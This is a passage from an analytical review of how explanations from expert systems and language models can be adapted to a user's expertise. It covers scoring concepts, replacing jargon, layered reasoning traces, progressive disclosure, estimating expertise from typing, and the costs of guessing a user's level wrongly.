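| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Certainty of next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperparathyroidism | 3 | 8 | 0.9 |
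| Raised cyclic AMP (a chemical messenger in cells) | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Increased activity of osteoclasts (cells that break down bone) | 8 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Hypercalcemia (too much calcium in the blood) | 3 | 8 | 0.9 |
| Increased calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | |

The program uses two numbers to decide which concepts to mention. One is the user's expertise, E, on a scale from 1 to 10. The other is a detail level, D, which is E + 2 unless the user asks for more. The program includes a concept if at least one of these conditions is true:

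- Its complexity is between E and D, including E and D themselves.
- Its importance is at least E + 2.
- It is at the start or end of the chain.

The lower limit on complexity removes concepts that the user probably finds obvious, and the upper limit removes those that are too detailed. If the program omits B from the chain A → B → C, it bridges the gap by stating that A causes C.

Wallis and Shortliffe give three explanations of the whole chain:

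| User | Complexity range | Explanation | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| E = 3 | 3 to 5 | Hyperparathyroidism → hypercalcemia → kidney stones | 2 |
| E = 3, after asking for more detail | 3 to 7 | Hyperparathyroidism → bone breakdown → hypercalcemia → urinary calcium → kidney stones | 4 |
| E = 6 | 6 to 8 | Hyperparathyroidism → osteoclast activity → bone breakdown → hypercalcemia → urinary calcium → kidney stones | 5 |

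A request for more detail raises D by 2, which adds bone breakdown (complexity 6) and urinary calcium (complexity 7). At E = 6, hypercalcemia's complexity is below the range, but the program keeps it because its importance of 8 equals E + 2.

When a chain branches, the program can first show only the ends of the branches. In another example, a patient has too much calcium in the blood, and the program first names two causes, immobilization and cancer. If the user asks for more detail, it shows that both act through the breakdown of bone.

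Rules have complexity scores too, because a complicated mechanism can connect two simple concepts. If a rule is too complex for the user, the program adds a short justification written by its builders. For example, one rule is that bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The justification explains that the breakdown releases bilirubin into the fetus's blood, and the bilirubin then passes into the fluid. The program also lists other possible causes, such as the mother's blood getting into the fluid after an injury, because inferring the cause from bilirubin is uncertain.

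Less expert users therefore get fewer steps but more justification for the difficult ones. This is close to the design rule for novices, except that the added justification can make a novice's explanation longer than an expert's.

### What happens near the top of the scale?

The three explanations get longer as the user has more expertise or asks for more detail. Wallis and Shortliffe don't show what happens to the whole chain at other levels. The figures below come from applying their rules to the same scores, with the default level of detail. Only the figures for levels 3 and 6 match examples in the chapter.

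| Expertise (E) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At E = 9, the complexity range is 9 to 11, and a concept outside it needs an importance of 11 to be included. Cyclic AMP is the only intermediate concept included, so the explanation is that hyperparathyroidism raises cyclic AMP, which causes kidney stones. The near-expert sees one of the two concepts with the lowest importance score but not hypercalcemia, which is tied for the highest. At E = 10, the explanation includes no intermediate concepts, so the user learns only that hyperparathyroidism causes kidney stones, not how.

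Simple concepts are omitted because an expert could fill in the missing links from memory, but an expert who wants to check the reasoning may still need those links. The jump from cyclic AMP to kidney stones leaves out the two least certain steps in the chain, with certainty factors of 0.6 and 0.5. It also leaves out hypercalcemia, which a doctor can check with a blood test.

Asking for more detail wouldn't help the expert, because it raises only the upper limit and the missing concepts are below the lower limit. To see them, the expert would have to claim to know less or already know which link to ask about.

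The bottom of the scale is also odd, because a complete beginner gets five statements while a user at level 3 gets two. The importance threshold is E + 2, so it is only 3 for the beginner and almost every statement is included. Cognitive load theory gives some reason to spell out more links for a beginner, but not to drop most of them two levels later.

A fixed importance threshold would avoid some of these problems. If the program always mentioned concepts with an importance of 8 or more, hypercalcemia would appear at every level. The explanation at E = 9 would have three statements instead of two, and the beginner's would also have three.

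Wallis and Shortliffe describe the chain as highly simplified, and a real network might have better scores. They also suggest calculating the scores from the network instead of having builders set them by hand. They report no test with users, so nobody knows whether physicians or students would have noticed these problems.

### Changing the words instead of the steps

An explanation with fewer steps can still contain words the reader doesn't understand. For example, a student who wants to know about cyclic AMP still sees that term. *User-aware Explications of Ontology Consequences* (Peñaloza and Turhan, 2022) proposes a method that replaces an explanation's jargon and keeps its logic.

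The method works on statements in a description logic, like the proofs that Alrabbaa and colleagues tested. It starts with a list of terms ordered by how technical they are. A user picks a term, and the program assumes that they understand it and every term that is no more technical. The program also needs a dictionary that defines technical terms using words that are no more technical than the term itself. Peñaloza and Turhan's example has three definitions:

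- A monotreme is an oviparous mammal.
- A mammal is a milk-producing animal.
- An oviparous animal is an egg-laying animal.

Suppose a user understands "mammal" but not "oviparous". The program replaces "monotreme" with "oviparous mammal", and then replaces "oviparous" with its definition. The result, "egg-laying mammal", means the same as "monotreme" under these definitions.

The program could go further and produce "egg-laying, milk-producing animal", but this is longer and might offend someone who knows what a mammal is. Peñaloza and Turhan therefore look for the most technical wording the user can understand. This is a sensible way to spare experts definitions they don't need.

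Finding that wording is harder than replacing one word at a time. Suppose that the dictionary instead defines a monotreme as an "egg-laying mammal", and that the user also understands "oviparous". The best wording is now "oviparous mammal", but the program can't simply replace "egg-laying" with "oviparous", because the definition of "oviparous" also requires "animal". It first has to make the explanation less technical by breaking "mammal" into "milk-producing animal". It can then combine "egg-laying" with "animal" to get "oviparous", and use "animal" again to rebuild "mammal".

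Some terms have several definitions, and choosing the wrong one can lead to a dead end. If the program replaces "monotreme" with "oviparous, endothermic animal", a user who doesn't understand "endothermic" still won't understand the explanation unless the dictionary has a simpler definition of that word. If the dictionary is incomplete, there may be no solution.

Requiring exactly the same meaning is also very strict. Peñaloza and Turhan motivate their method with a biology application that mentions *Zaglossus bruijni* when the user would understand "echidna". But there is more than one species of echidna, so the familiar word loses information. Similarly, "a chemical messenger in cells" would help a student understand cyclic AMP, but cells have other messengers. A definition that picked out cyclic AMP exactly would probably have to describe its chemical structure, which wouldn't help a novice.

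Peñaloza and Turhan suggest allowing approximate definitions in future work. Approximate definitions would make the method more useful but remove its guarantee that the simpler explanation means the same as the original. They don't test the method on users. The method changes only the vocabulary, so it doesn't shorten long arguments.

### Adding layers to a language model's trace

Both methods need knowledge that someone has already divided into concepts and rules. A language model's trace is ordinary text, so a program has to find the structure in it first. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for traces from DeepSeek R1.

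ReTrace splits a trace into numbered steps at each line break. A second language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then groups neighbouring steps into four phases: defining the problem, finding a first solution, checking and revising it, and giving the final answer. Within each phase it marks smaller parts, such as "Try Alternative" or "Abandonment", and it summarises every phase and part. Users see the phase summaries first. They can click on a phase to see its parts, and click again to read the original text.

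In one example, Betty is saving for a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice that. R1 works out that she has $95 and needs $5 more. It then adds the numbers again, rereads the question and solves the problem with algebra, and gets $5 every time. ReTrace groups all of this checking under a single summary, which a reader can skip.

Checking can take up most of a trace. In Felder and colleagues' user study, it accounted for 88%, 65% and 46% of the steps in the three problems. One participant noticed that R1 had already solved every problem by the end of the second phase.

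Before that study, three machine-learning experts and one visualisation expert tried early versions of the display. All four read the summaries first and opened only the parts they wanted. One said, "I will first read the summarization and the label", and would then narrow the search. The sample was small, the participants had machine-learning expertise, and the display encouraged them to read this way. Still, the result is some evidence against assuming that experts want to start with the full trace.

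The main study had 18 participants, 11 of them from computer science and engineering. Each saw one trace as raw text, one as a set of expandable blocks and one as a timeline. The table gives medians except in the last two rows.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy (0 to 2) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was checking (percentage points) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
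| Ease of the task (1 to 7) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
| Found where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged correctly whether the answer was right | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

Compared with raw text, the blocks significantly reduced workload (p = 0.014), and the timeline made the task feel significantly easier (p = 0.016). All but one participant preferred one of the two new displays. Participants weren't significantly faster with the new displays, perhaps because they spent time exploring them.

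The evidence on understanding is weaker than it looks. The displays stated how much of the trace consisted of checking, so the small errors in the second row mainly show that people could read that figure on the screen. The summaries participants wrote are better evidence, although people using the displays could borrow from the summaries that Gemini had written.

The study can't show whether layers help people catch mistakes, because nearly everyone could judge the answers correctly with any display, and probably without a trace. One problem was to work out how many clips someone sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Schröppel's participants also liked a more structured format, but they were no better at judging solutions with it.

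Layers have one clear advantage over an ordinary trace summary, which is that a reader of ReTrace can open the original text and check a calculation that the summary mentions but doesn't include. But the reader has to suspect a problem first, and Gemini's labels can be misleading. In the wallet example, ReTrace uses the label "Correction" for a passage where R1 repeats its sums and finds no error. Someone who read only the label might think the model had made a mistake.

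### What does a language model not supply?

A designer could combine these methods by scoring the steps in a trace, dropping those that don't suit the reader and rewriting the jargon in the rest. A language model could attempt each task, but its output would lack some of what the original methods depended on.

A trace has no complexity or importance scores. A designer could ask a model for them, but small differences in the scores can change what a user sees. In the kidney-stone example, if the importance of hypercalcemia were 7 instead of 8, a user at level 6 would no longer see it, and the explanation would go straight from bone breakdown to calcium in the urine. The model would have to score the same concept consistently, whereas the people who built Wallis and Shortliffe's system could set each score once and keep it. The scores would also have to match what users find difficult.

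Skipping steps and joining what remains is also riskier in a trace than in the kidney-stone network. Every link in the network is a rule in the knowledge base, so rules still support a statement that skips two links. Neighbouring passages in a trace may be unconnected, since the model may have abandoned the first. In the case Yan and colleagues described, a model considered adenosine for a patient with asthma, found that it was unsafe and switched to verapamil. If a program removed the safety finding because it looked too detailed, the shortened trace would mention both drugs but not the reason for choosing between them.

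Language models are good at putting jargon into plain words, but they may change the meaning. "Egg-laying animal" is simpler than "egg-laying mammal", but it also describes a hen. If both definitions are written in a description logic, a program can detect this error by checking whether they are equivalent, but it can't run the same check on ordinary English.

Arranging a trace in layers cannot make it more faithful to the computation behind the answer. In Wallis and Shortliffe's design, the network that supplies the explanation can also do the reasoning, so the most detailed layer describes how the system reached its conclusion. In ReTrace, the most detailed layer is the text that R1 wrote, and Felder and colleagues make no claim about how accurately it represents the model's underlying process.

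### Does showing less at first reduce effort?

*Progressive disclosure* means showing a short explanation first and more detail on request. The usability specialist Jakob Nielsen, in *Progressive Disclosure*, claims that four decades of evidence support it, and that it helps novices learn faster and make fewer errors, while experts need only one extra click. His claim is about software in general. That click may matter more for explanations, since Everett found that a single keystroke might affect whether someone looks at an explanation.

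Interviews and observations in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) suggest that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence, and that they would rather have guidance than see everything at once. The paper therefore recommends a layered design for people who are tired or short of time. But users who read only the first sentence of an AI explanation won't see a warning in the second layer, so designers can't rely on one there.

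Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, arrived at the same technique by studying the effects of too much detail. Their system, the E-meter, estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up the emotional associations of individual words. One version showed only an overall gauge, while the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the result.

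One hundred people tried both versions. They expected the version with coloured words to perform better but changed their minds after using it. Their comments suggested that the colours were distracting and undermined their simple ideas about how the system worked. For example, a system that scores words separately might colour "happy" green in "I am not happy", which reveals a weakness that the overall gauge hides.

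After a second study, Springer and Whittaker suggested that users may benefit from starting with simplified feedback that hides potential errors. This could help people learn the basics, but hiding errors is questionable in a system that gives advice. The E-meter's estimates were wrong by about 16 points out of 100 on average, so users who lost confidence in it had good reason. If a simple first layer makes a system look more reliable than it is, people who stop there may trust it too much. Springer and Whittaker based their recommendation on reactions to two separate designs and didn't report testing a display that moved from one to the other.

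Anik and Bunt (2026) tested this more directly in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*. They gave 32 people explanations of an AI system's training data, including where the data came from and what it contained. The explanations were either summaries or detailed accounts, with or without progressive disclosure.

Detailed explanations led to higher ratings of trust, fairness and understanding. They also increased cognitive load, but people still preferred them. Progressive disclosure did not effectively reduce the load, although people felt they learned more with it. The extra load may not have been a serious problem. A follow-up article, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026), describes cognitive load as moderate even for the detailed explanations, with an average of 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

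The study's task may explain why progressive disclosure didn't help more. Participants had to assess the AI system's strengths and weaknesses, which gave them a reason to open every layer, and layers save effort only if people leave some closed. The study's 32 participants may also have been too few to detect a modest reduction in cognitive load.

*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, a page on Anik's website, describes detailed explanations with progressive disclosure as the best combination, with a cognitive load similar to that of the summaries. This contradicts both articles, which agree with each other and are the better guide.

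Anik and Bunt also tried to measure what people had understood by judging the accuracy of people's criticisms of the system. They consider this a weak measure because people could draw different, defensible conclusions from the same facts. They also noticed that people read some parts of the detailed explanations and overlooked others. Such readers may feel well informed and still miss something important.

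The study also tested descriptions of data, which differ from a chain of reasoning because a reader can skip the section on where the data came from and still understand the section on what it contains. In the kidney-stone chain, a reader who skips the hypercalcemia step may not understand why bone breakdown leads to stones.

### When the important facts are in a lower layer

*Better Together?* shows what can go wrong when people using layered explanations have to choose which details to open. Its 43 participants, all AI novices, took part in eight focus groups or 12 individual interviews. They had to decide whether Austria's employment agency should use an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' chances of finding work. The algorithm was real, but the agency put it on hold in 2021 without using it on live cases.

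The researchers wrote 36 questions and answers on sheets of paper, covering the data, how the system worked, how staff would use it and the political context. Each topic had three levels of detail. Participants started with base-level sheets and could ask for any of the others.

One task was to work out whether the algorithm would give a fictional man named Harald a high, medium or low chance of employment. The base level gave only rough weights for features such as age and education, which were enough for a reasonable guess. To calculate his score, people needed the exact weights, which were on a more detailed sheet.

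None of the focus groups did the calculation, though people working alone often did. Members of one group couldn't understand why the general weights differed from the exact calculation, and one said, "That doesn't click for me right now." The researchers concluded that the levels of detail had obscured the actual weights.

The weights also affected people's opinions of the algorithm. In one group, a participant who had supported it was shocked to learn that it favoured men over women and counted caring responsibilities only against women. Three of the group's four members switched from supporting the algorithm to opposing it. The only group to vote in favour had concentrated on the sheets about data and paid little attention to the features and weights. Its members were retired and said that the decision wouldn't affect them, so their choice of reading may not have been the main reason for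 their vote. But the design let them vote without considering the facts that had changed other people's minds.

People working alone asked for at least as many sheets as the groups did and generally did better on the tasks. AI novices can therefore make good use of detailed layers if they have time to concentrate, which is a reason not to limit them to the shortest explanation. However, the interviews lasted about an hour, longer than most people would spend on an explanation in daily life.

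Participants' ratings of their own understanding mostly stayed the same, although many said in conversation that they understood more. One explained that her understanding was still "good" but much better informed than before. People may judge how much they understand relative to how much they know there is to learn, and each new layer reveals more to learn. If so, a layer could help people without raising their ratings. In Anik and Bunt's study, by contrast, detail raised people's ratings of their understanding, so a designer can't correct the ratings by assuming that detail always shifts them in the same direction.

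The researchers recommend making all relevant information available as early as possible. That is hard to reconcile with participants' complaints that there was already too much information. One compromise would be to put the exact weights on a separate sheet but state on the first sheet that the algorithm gives women a lower score than otherwise identical men. That one sentence would show readers why they might want to see the rest.

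## How can a system judge what its user knows, and does adapting to it help?

Layered explanations let users choose how much detail to read, but users may not know which layer contains what they need. A system could instead choose for them, but it would need a *user model*, a record of its estimates of what each user knows and wants.

An early paper, *The Need for User Models in Generating Expert System Explanations*, argued that a system needs a separate model of each user if its users differ in their subject knowledge, goals, plans or preferences.

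### Asking, sorting and inferring

The simplest way to find out what people know is to ask them, and their answers can be fairly accurate. In *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail*, Obaidi, Fischbach and colleagues (2025) asked 58 people to rate their knowledge of office software and web browsers and then take a short quiz on each. The ratings correlated with the quiz results at 0.62 for office software and 0.57 for browsers, where 1 would mean that both ranked people identically. But users would soon tire of a system that asked them about every new topic.

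Another method is to sort users into fixed tiers, such as GUIDON's beginner, advanced, practitioner and expert. A designer can write and test one explanation for each tier, but a single tier can't describe a medical student who knows a lot about bacteria and little about drugs.

A system can also infer what users know from what they type. *The Need for User Models* proposed "eavesdropping" on the user's dialogue with the system. For example, a doctor who asks whether low potassium should change the digitalis dose probably suspects a connection between the two. Eavesdropping gives the system evidence about one concept at a time, and Gilbert doubted that a typical session yields enough to be useful.

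*Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) lists other signs of expertise that researchers have tried, including users' vocabulary, the kinds of error they make and how they search for information. All of these can mislead. Experts may simplify a question to save time, and novices may copy technical terms they don't understand.

### Estimating expertise from typing

Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, tried to reduce this ambiguity by combining the wording of a question with the way the user typed it. Their system makes a new estimate for every question, on a scale of novice, beginner, intermediate, proficient and expert. It works in four steps:

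1. It records when the user presses and releases each key. For each word, it calculates how long the user held the keys down, how long the gaps between keys were and how much these times varied. It also counts backspaces and measures typing speed.
2. It gives a language model the question, the typing data and ten other questions from the same user, each with the user's own rating of their expertise.
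3. The model estimates the user's usual level from the ten examples and then normally adjusts it by no more than one level. A request for a definition usually lowers the estimate, and a question about applying an idea can raise it. Hesitating over technical terms can lower it too, but fluent typing alone can't raise it.
4. A second prompt asks a language model to answer for someone at that level. It recommends simple, concrete explanations for novices and dense, precise ones for experts.

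Suppose a user's usual level is intermediate, and they retype "multilevel queue" twice before asking what it means. The retyping and the question both suggest a lower level, but together they reduce the estimate by only one level, to beginner.

In one real case, a computer science expert asked the chatbot for everything it knew about two ways of scheduling a computer's tasks. The model classified the user as a novice from the wording alone, but correctly chose "expert" when it also had typing data, which showed that the user had typed the technical terms fluently. In another case, the model rated a chemistry beginner as proficient based on fluent typing alone, and adding the wording corrected the mistake.

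### How accurate were the estimates?

Forty students with backgrounds in chemistry, computer science or business asked 1,270 questions about all three subjects. Before sending each question, they rated their own expertise on it. The table shows how far the estimates were from these ratings. The second row is calculated from the number of questions at each level.

| Method | Average error (levels) |
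|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 1.16 |
| Always guessing "novice" | 0.95 |
| Typing data and self-rated examples | 0.79 |
| Wording and self-rated examples | 0.49 |
| ExPerT (all three) | 0.40 |

Park and colleagues report that ExPerT reduced the error by 65.7% compared with the best earlier method. But that method did worse than always guessing "novice", which is a good guess here because students gave themselves that rating on 651 of the questions. Compared with using only wording and self-rated examples, which is a fairer baseline, adding the typing data reduced the error by about 18%.

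ExPerT still depends on asking people about their expertise. It did worse when the ten examples came from other users, so a new user would have to rate several questions before it could give its best estimates. It was also much worse at recognising experts than novices, perhaps because students rated themselves as experts on only 45 questions.

These figures measure agreement with students' self-ratings, which had some support from quiz scores. On a nine-question quiz, students who rated themselves proficient or expert in a task averaged more than 7, while self-rated novices averaged between 5 and 6.

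### Did people prefer the adapted answers?

In the main study, the chatbot adapted its answers to the students' own ratings, not to ExPerT's estimates. Average satisfaction rose from 3.71 out of 5 with ordinary answers to 4.36 with adapted ones. Sixteen students later returned to rate three new answers to each of 522 questions they had asked before.

| Self-rated expertise | Questions | Ordinary answer | Adapted to self-rating | Adapted to ExPerT's estimate |
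|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 291 | 3.60 | 4.08 | 4.02 |
| Beginner | 72 | 3.49 | 4.15 | 3.96 |
| Intermediate | 90 | 3.66 | 3.67 | 3.83 |
| Proficient | 44 | 3.57 | 3.89 | 3.91 |
| Expert | 25 | 3.52 | 4.28 | 4.12 |

Overall, students liked both kinds of adapted answer significantly more than ordinary ones, and liked the two about equally. So ExPerT's mistakes seem to have hardly reduced satisfaction.

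One possible reason is that an exact match to the student's level doesn't matter much. The prompt for adapted answers also contained advice on writing good explanations, which could improve an answer for anyone. To separate the two effects, researchers could write some answers for the wrong level. If students liked those just as much, the benefit would come from the advice, not the match.

The study also can't show whether adapted answers helped students learn, because students took the quiz after seeing both ordinary and adapted answers. A novice might even prefer a simple answer because it leaves out a difficult but important exception.

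### Could one explanation suit everyone?

A system doesn't need a user model if the same explanation works for novices and experts. Schott, Hienert and colleagues (2026) tested this in *I don't know anything about laptops!* with Cleo, a scripted chatbot that advises people on buying a laptop. Cleo asked 251 people what they would use a laptop for and then recommended specifications for the display, memory, storage, processor and graphics. The researchers counted people as experts if they rated their own knowledge of laptops at least 5 out of 7.

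Each person saw one of four formats. The first gave only specifications, such as 8–16 GB of RAM. The second added a category, such as "entry-level to mid-range". The third instead added an explanation, such as that RAM is working memory and helps a laptop handle several tasks at once. The fourth added both. The table shows average ratings out of 5.

| | Specifications only | With category | With explanation | With both |
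|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right amount of information (novices) | 3.10 | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.91 |
| Right amount of information (experts) | 3.26 | 3.25 | 3.69 | 3.96 |
| Learned something new (novices) | 2.86 | 2.87 | 3.73 | 3.97 |
| Learned something new (experts) | 2.87 | 2.86 | 3.14 | 3.20 |
| Added information was helpful (novices) | – | 2.97 | 3.88 | 4.20 |
| Added information was helpful (experts) | – | 4.04 | 4.14 | 3.92 |

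Novices felt they learned more when Cleo explained the terms. Categories alone didn't help them, probably because knowing that 16 GB is "mid-range" means little to someone who doesn't know what RAM does. In written comments, 60% of novices who saw no explanations were confused about the terms, compared with 34% of those who saw the fullest format.

Experts' ratings didn't differ significantly between formats, although Schott and colleagues had expected experts to prefer the bare specifications, as the expertise reversal effect would suggest. Experts' average rating for the amount of information was highest with the fullest format. The researchers therefore recommend giving everyone the specifications, categories and explanations.

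This is good advice for a short chat where an expert can skip a familiar sentence, but it may not apply to several paragraphs of background before a diagnosis. With only about 30 experts per format, the experiment could also have missed a mild dislike of the extra text. Nobody had to choose a laptop, so it is unclear whether the explanations would have led to better purchases.

Experts did want something different from novices. When the researchers asked what else would have helped, 36% of experts and 12% of novices mentioned missing details such as price, brand or weight. Shorter explanations would not have supplied these details.

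### Are knowledge and personality good guides?

Obaidi and colleagues found no sign that knowledge determines how much detail people want, so their results don't support using a quiz score to choose the length of an explanation. Participants chose among five levels of detail, illustrated by descriptions of a function for inserting images. The correlation between quiz results and preferred detail was −0.07 for office software and −0.03 for browsers. The middle level was the most popular for both.

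For office software, people who knew more tended to choose simpler forms of explanation, such as short text instead of a video (a correlation of −0.49). There was no clear relationship between knowledge and preferred form for browsers.

The survey could have missed a modest relationship, because with only 53 answers about office software, the margin of error on the correlation is about ±0.27. Most participants also knew the software well, so there were few novices for comparison. Participants stated preferences about everyday software without using the explanations, so the survey provides little evidence about what would help them check an AI's advice.

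Personality might be a better guide, since people who enjoy effortful thinking may be more willing to read a long explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested this with 288 people who each decided whether to approve eight loans. Some had no help, some saw an AI's prediction with its confidence and overall accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four types of explanation.

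The researchers divided participants into two groups by their need for cognition. When people saw explanations, the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the decisions (p = 0.47). Both groups ranked the explanation below the applicant's details in importance, but above the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy.

This is evidence against adapting explanations to one personality trait, but not against adapting them to expertise, since participants had little experience of approving loans. The experiment also didn't test adaptation itself, because everyone kept the same type of explanation throughout.

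The AI's confidence had a clearer effect. When it was high, people agreed with the AI more and found the decisions easier. But the researchers had chosen loans for which only half of the confident predictions were right. A system that shortened its explanations whenever it was confident could therefore leave out detail when people needed it.

### How often have researchers tested adaptation?

Researchers recommend adaptation more often than they test it. In *Explanation User Interfaces*, Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues (2025) reviewed 146 papers and described adaptability to different users and interactivity as the two key features of such interfaces. They counted 95 interfaces that were interactive and 47 that were not. They recommend adjusting the depth of explanations to users' expertise, but did not count how many interfaces do so. The number of interactive interfaces doesn't show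 how many adapt, because an interactive interface may offer every user the same options.

Other reviews, including Nunes and Jannach's, suggest the number is small. *Evaluating User Experience in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) found that only a few studies had tested the adaptive mechanism itself, usually by comparing versions of a system's behaviour. An expert interviewed for *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* called personalised AI explanations "virtually non-existent", but thought generative AI could now produce anything from an explanation for a five-year-old to technical formulas.

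Readers may not notice the differences between explanations adapted for different users. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), language models adapted explanations of a planning program's solutions to several types of user, and people tended to report better understanding with the adapted versions. But in a case study about construction, readers shown other explanations without labels identified the intended type of user only 49.8% of the time. They had the most trouble with explanations meant for non-experts.

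### What does a wrong guess cost?

If the system mistakes a novice for an expert, it may leave terms unexplained and skip steps. The novice may then give up, or trust the answer because it sounds sophisticated, as some people trusted the robot that displayed unlabelled numbers. If the system mistakes an expert for a novice, the expert has to read things she already knows and may not get the evidence she needs to check the answer.

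Mistaking a novice for an expert and mistaking an expert for a novice are often not equally harmful. Suppose a technical answer confuses a novice for five minutes, and a plain answer gives an expert one minute of unnecessary reading. If the probability that the user is an expert is *p*, a technical answer wastes 5 × (1 − *p*) minutes on average and a plain answer wastes *p* minutes. The technical answer is better only if *p* is greater than 5/6, or about 83%.

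Few systems could reach that certainty when experts are rare. If 40 of 1,000 users are experts, a system that recognises 90% of the experts but mistakes 5% of the others for experts would label 84 people as experts, only 36 of them correctly.

| | Novices who get a technical answer | Experts who get a plain answer | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapt to the system's guess | 48 | 4 | 244 |
| Give everyone a plain answer | 0 | 40 | 40 |

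Adaptation does much worse here even though the system is right about 95% of the time. This finding depends on how bad each mistake is assumed to be, and those assumptions would be very different if the plain answer left out a lab result that could alert a doctor to a dangerous dose. Including the lab result in both versions would then be safer than relying on a better guess about the reader.

A wrong guess could also reinforce itself. A novice who gets a technical answer may repeat its terms in his next question, which makes him look more like an expert. An expert who gets simple answers may start to phrase her questions more simply.

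### Who should choose the level?

Letting users choose would correct many of these mistakes, but only if they make the effort, which MYCIN's users seldom did. Novices may also not know what to ask for. Automatic adaptation avoids both problems, but *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* notes that it has mostly given users little control beyond rating their own expertise.

A system could combine the two by making a first guess, showing it to the user and letting them change it easily. For example, an answer could begin with "Explained for someone new to spectroscopy" and have buttons for a simpler or more technical version. By contrast, ExPerT's prompt told the model never to mention the user's level, so that students wouldn't know which answer was adapted. This was sensible in an experiment, but in a product it would leave people unaware that they were reading a simplified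 answer.

The system's estimate of a user's knowledge also needs to change with the topic. The students in the ExPerT study came from three fields, and a chemist could be a novice in accounting. Even within a session, some students raised their ratings as a topic became familiar and lowered them when they met an unexpected concept. A user model should therefore keep a separate estimate for each topic and give more weight to recent evidence.

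A detailed user model creates privacy risks too. A record of every topic on which someone seems ignorant could embarrass an employee if a manager saw it. Typing data can help identify people, because their typing patterns differ. Judging expertise from typing could also be unfair, since tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment can slow a person's typing. Park and colleagues suggest keeping the data on the user's own device, which would protect privacy but wouldn't stop the system from mistaking a disabled expert for a beginner. Asking people to choose a level avoids the need for typing data.

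### Can people contest a simplified explanation?

Simplified explanations may make it harder for novices to contest decisions about them. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan because it has recorded the applicant's monthly income as €2,400 instead of €4,200. The system shows specialists the recorded income and the required minimum of €3,000, but shows novices only that their income is too low. Only applicants who see the recorded figure could spot the mistake.

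An explanation can use simple words without leaving out the facts. "We recorded your income as €2,400 a month, and this loan requires €3,000" is short and plain, and it gives the applicant an income figure to check. A full reasoning trace might be less useful to the applicant if that figure were hard to find in the middle of it.

*Counterfactual explanations* can help in a similar way. They describe changes that would have led to a different decision, such as a higher income or a smaller loan. In Cau and Spano's experiment, people found them harder to understand than a chart showing how much each factor contributed, but follow-up analyses suggest the counterfactuals may have improved accuracy.

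This reply works only if designers decide which facts a person might need to dispute and include them at every level. Putting those facts in an optional layer isn't enough, because people may overlook them, as focus groups did with the Austrian algorithm's exact weights. The full record should also be available to everyone, whatever the system estimates they know, because an applicant who can't interpret it could take it to a lawyer or debt adviser who can.
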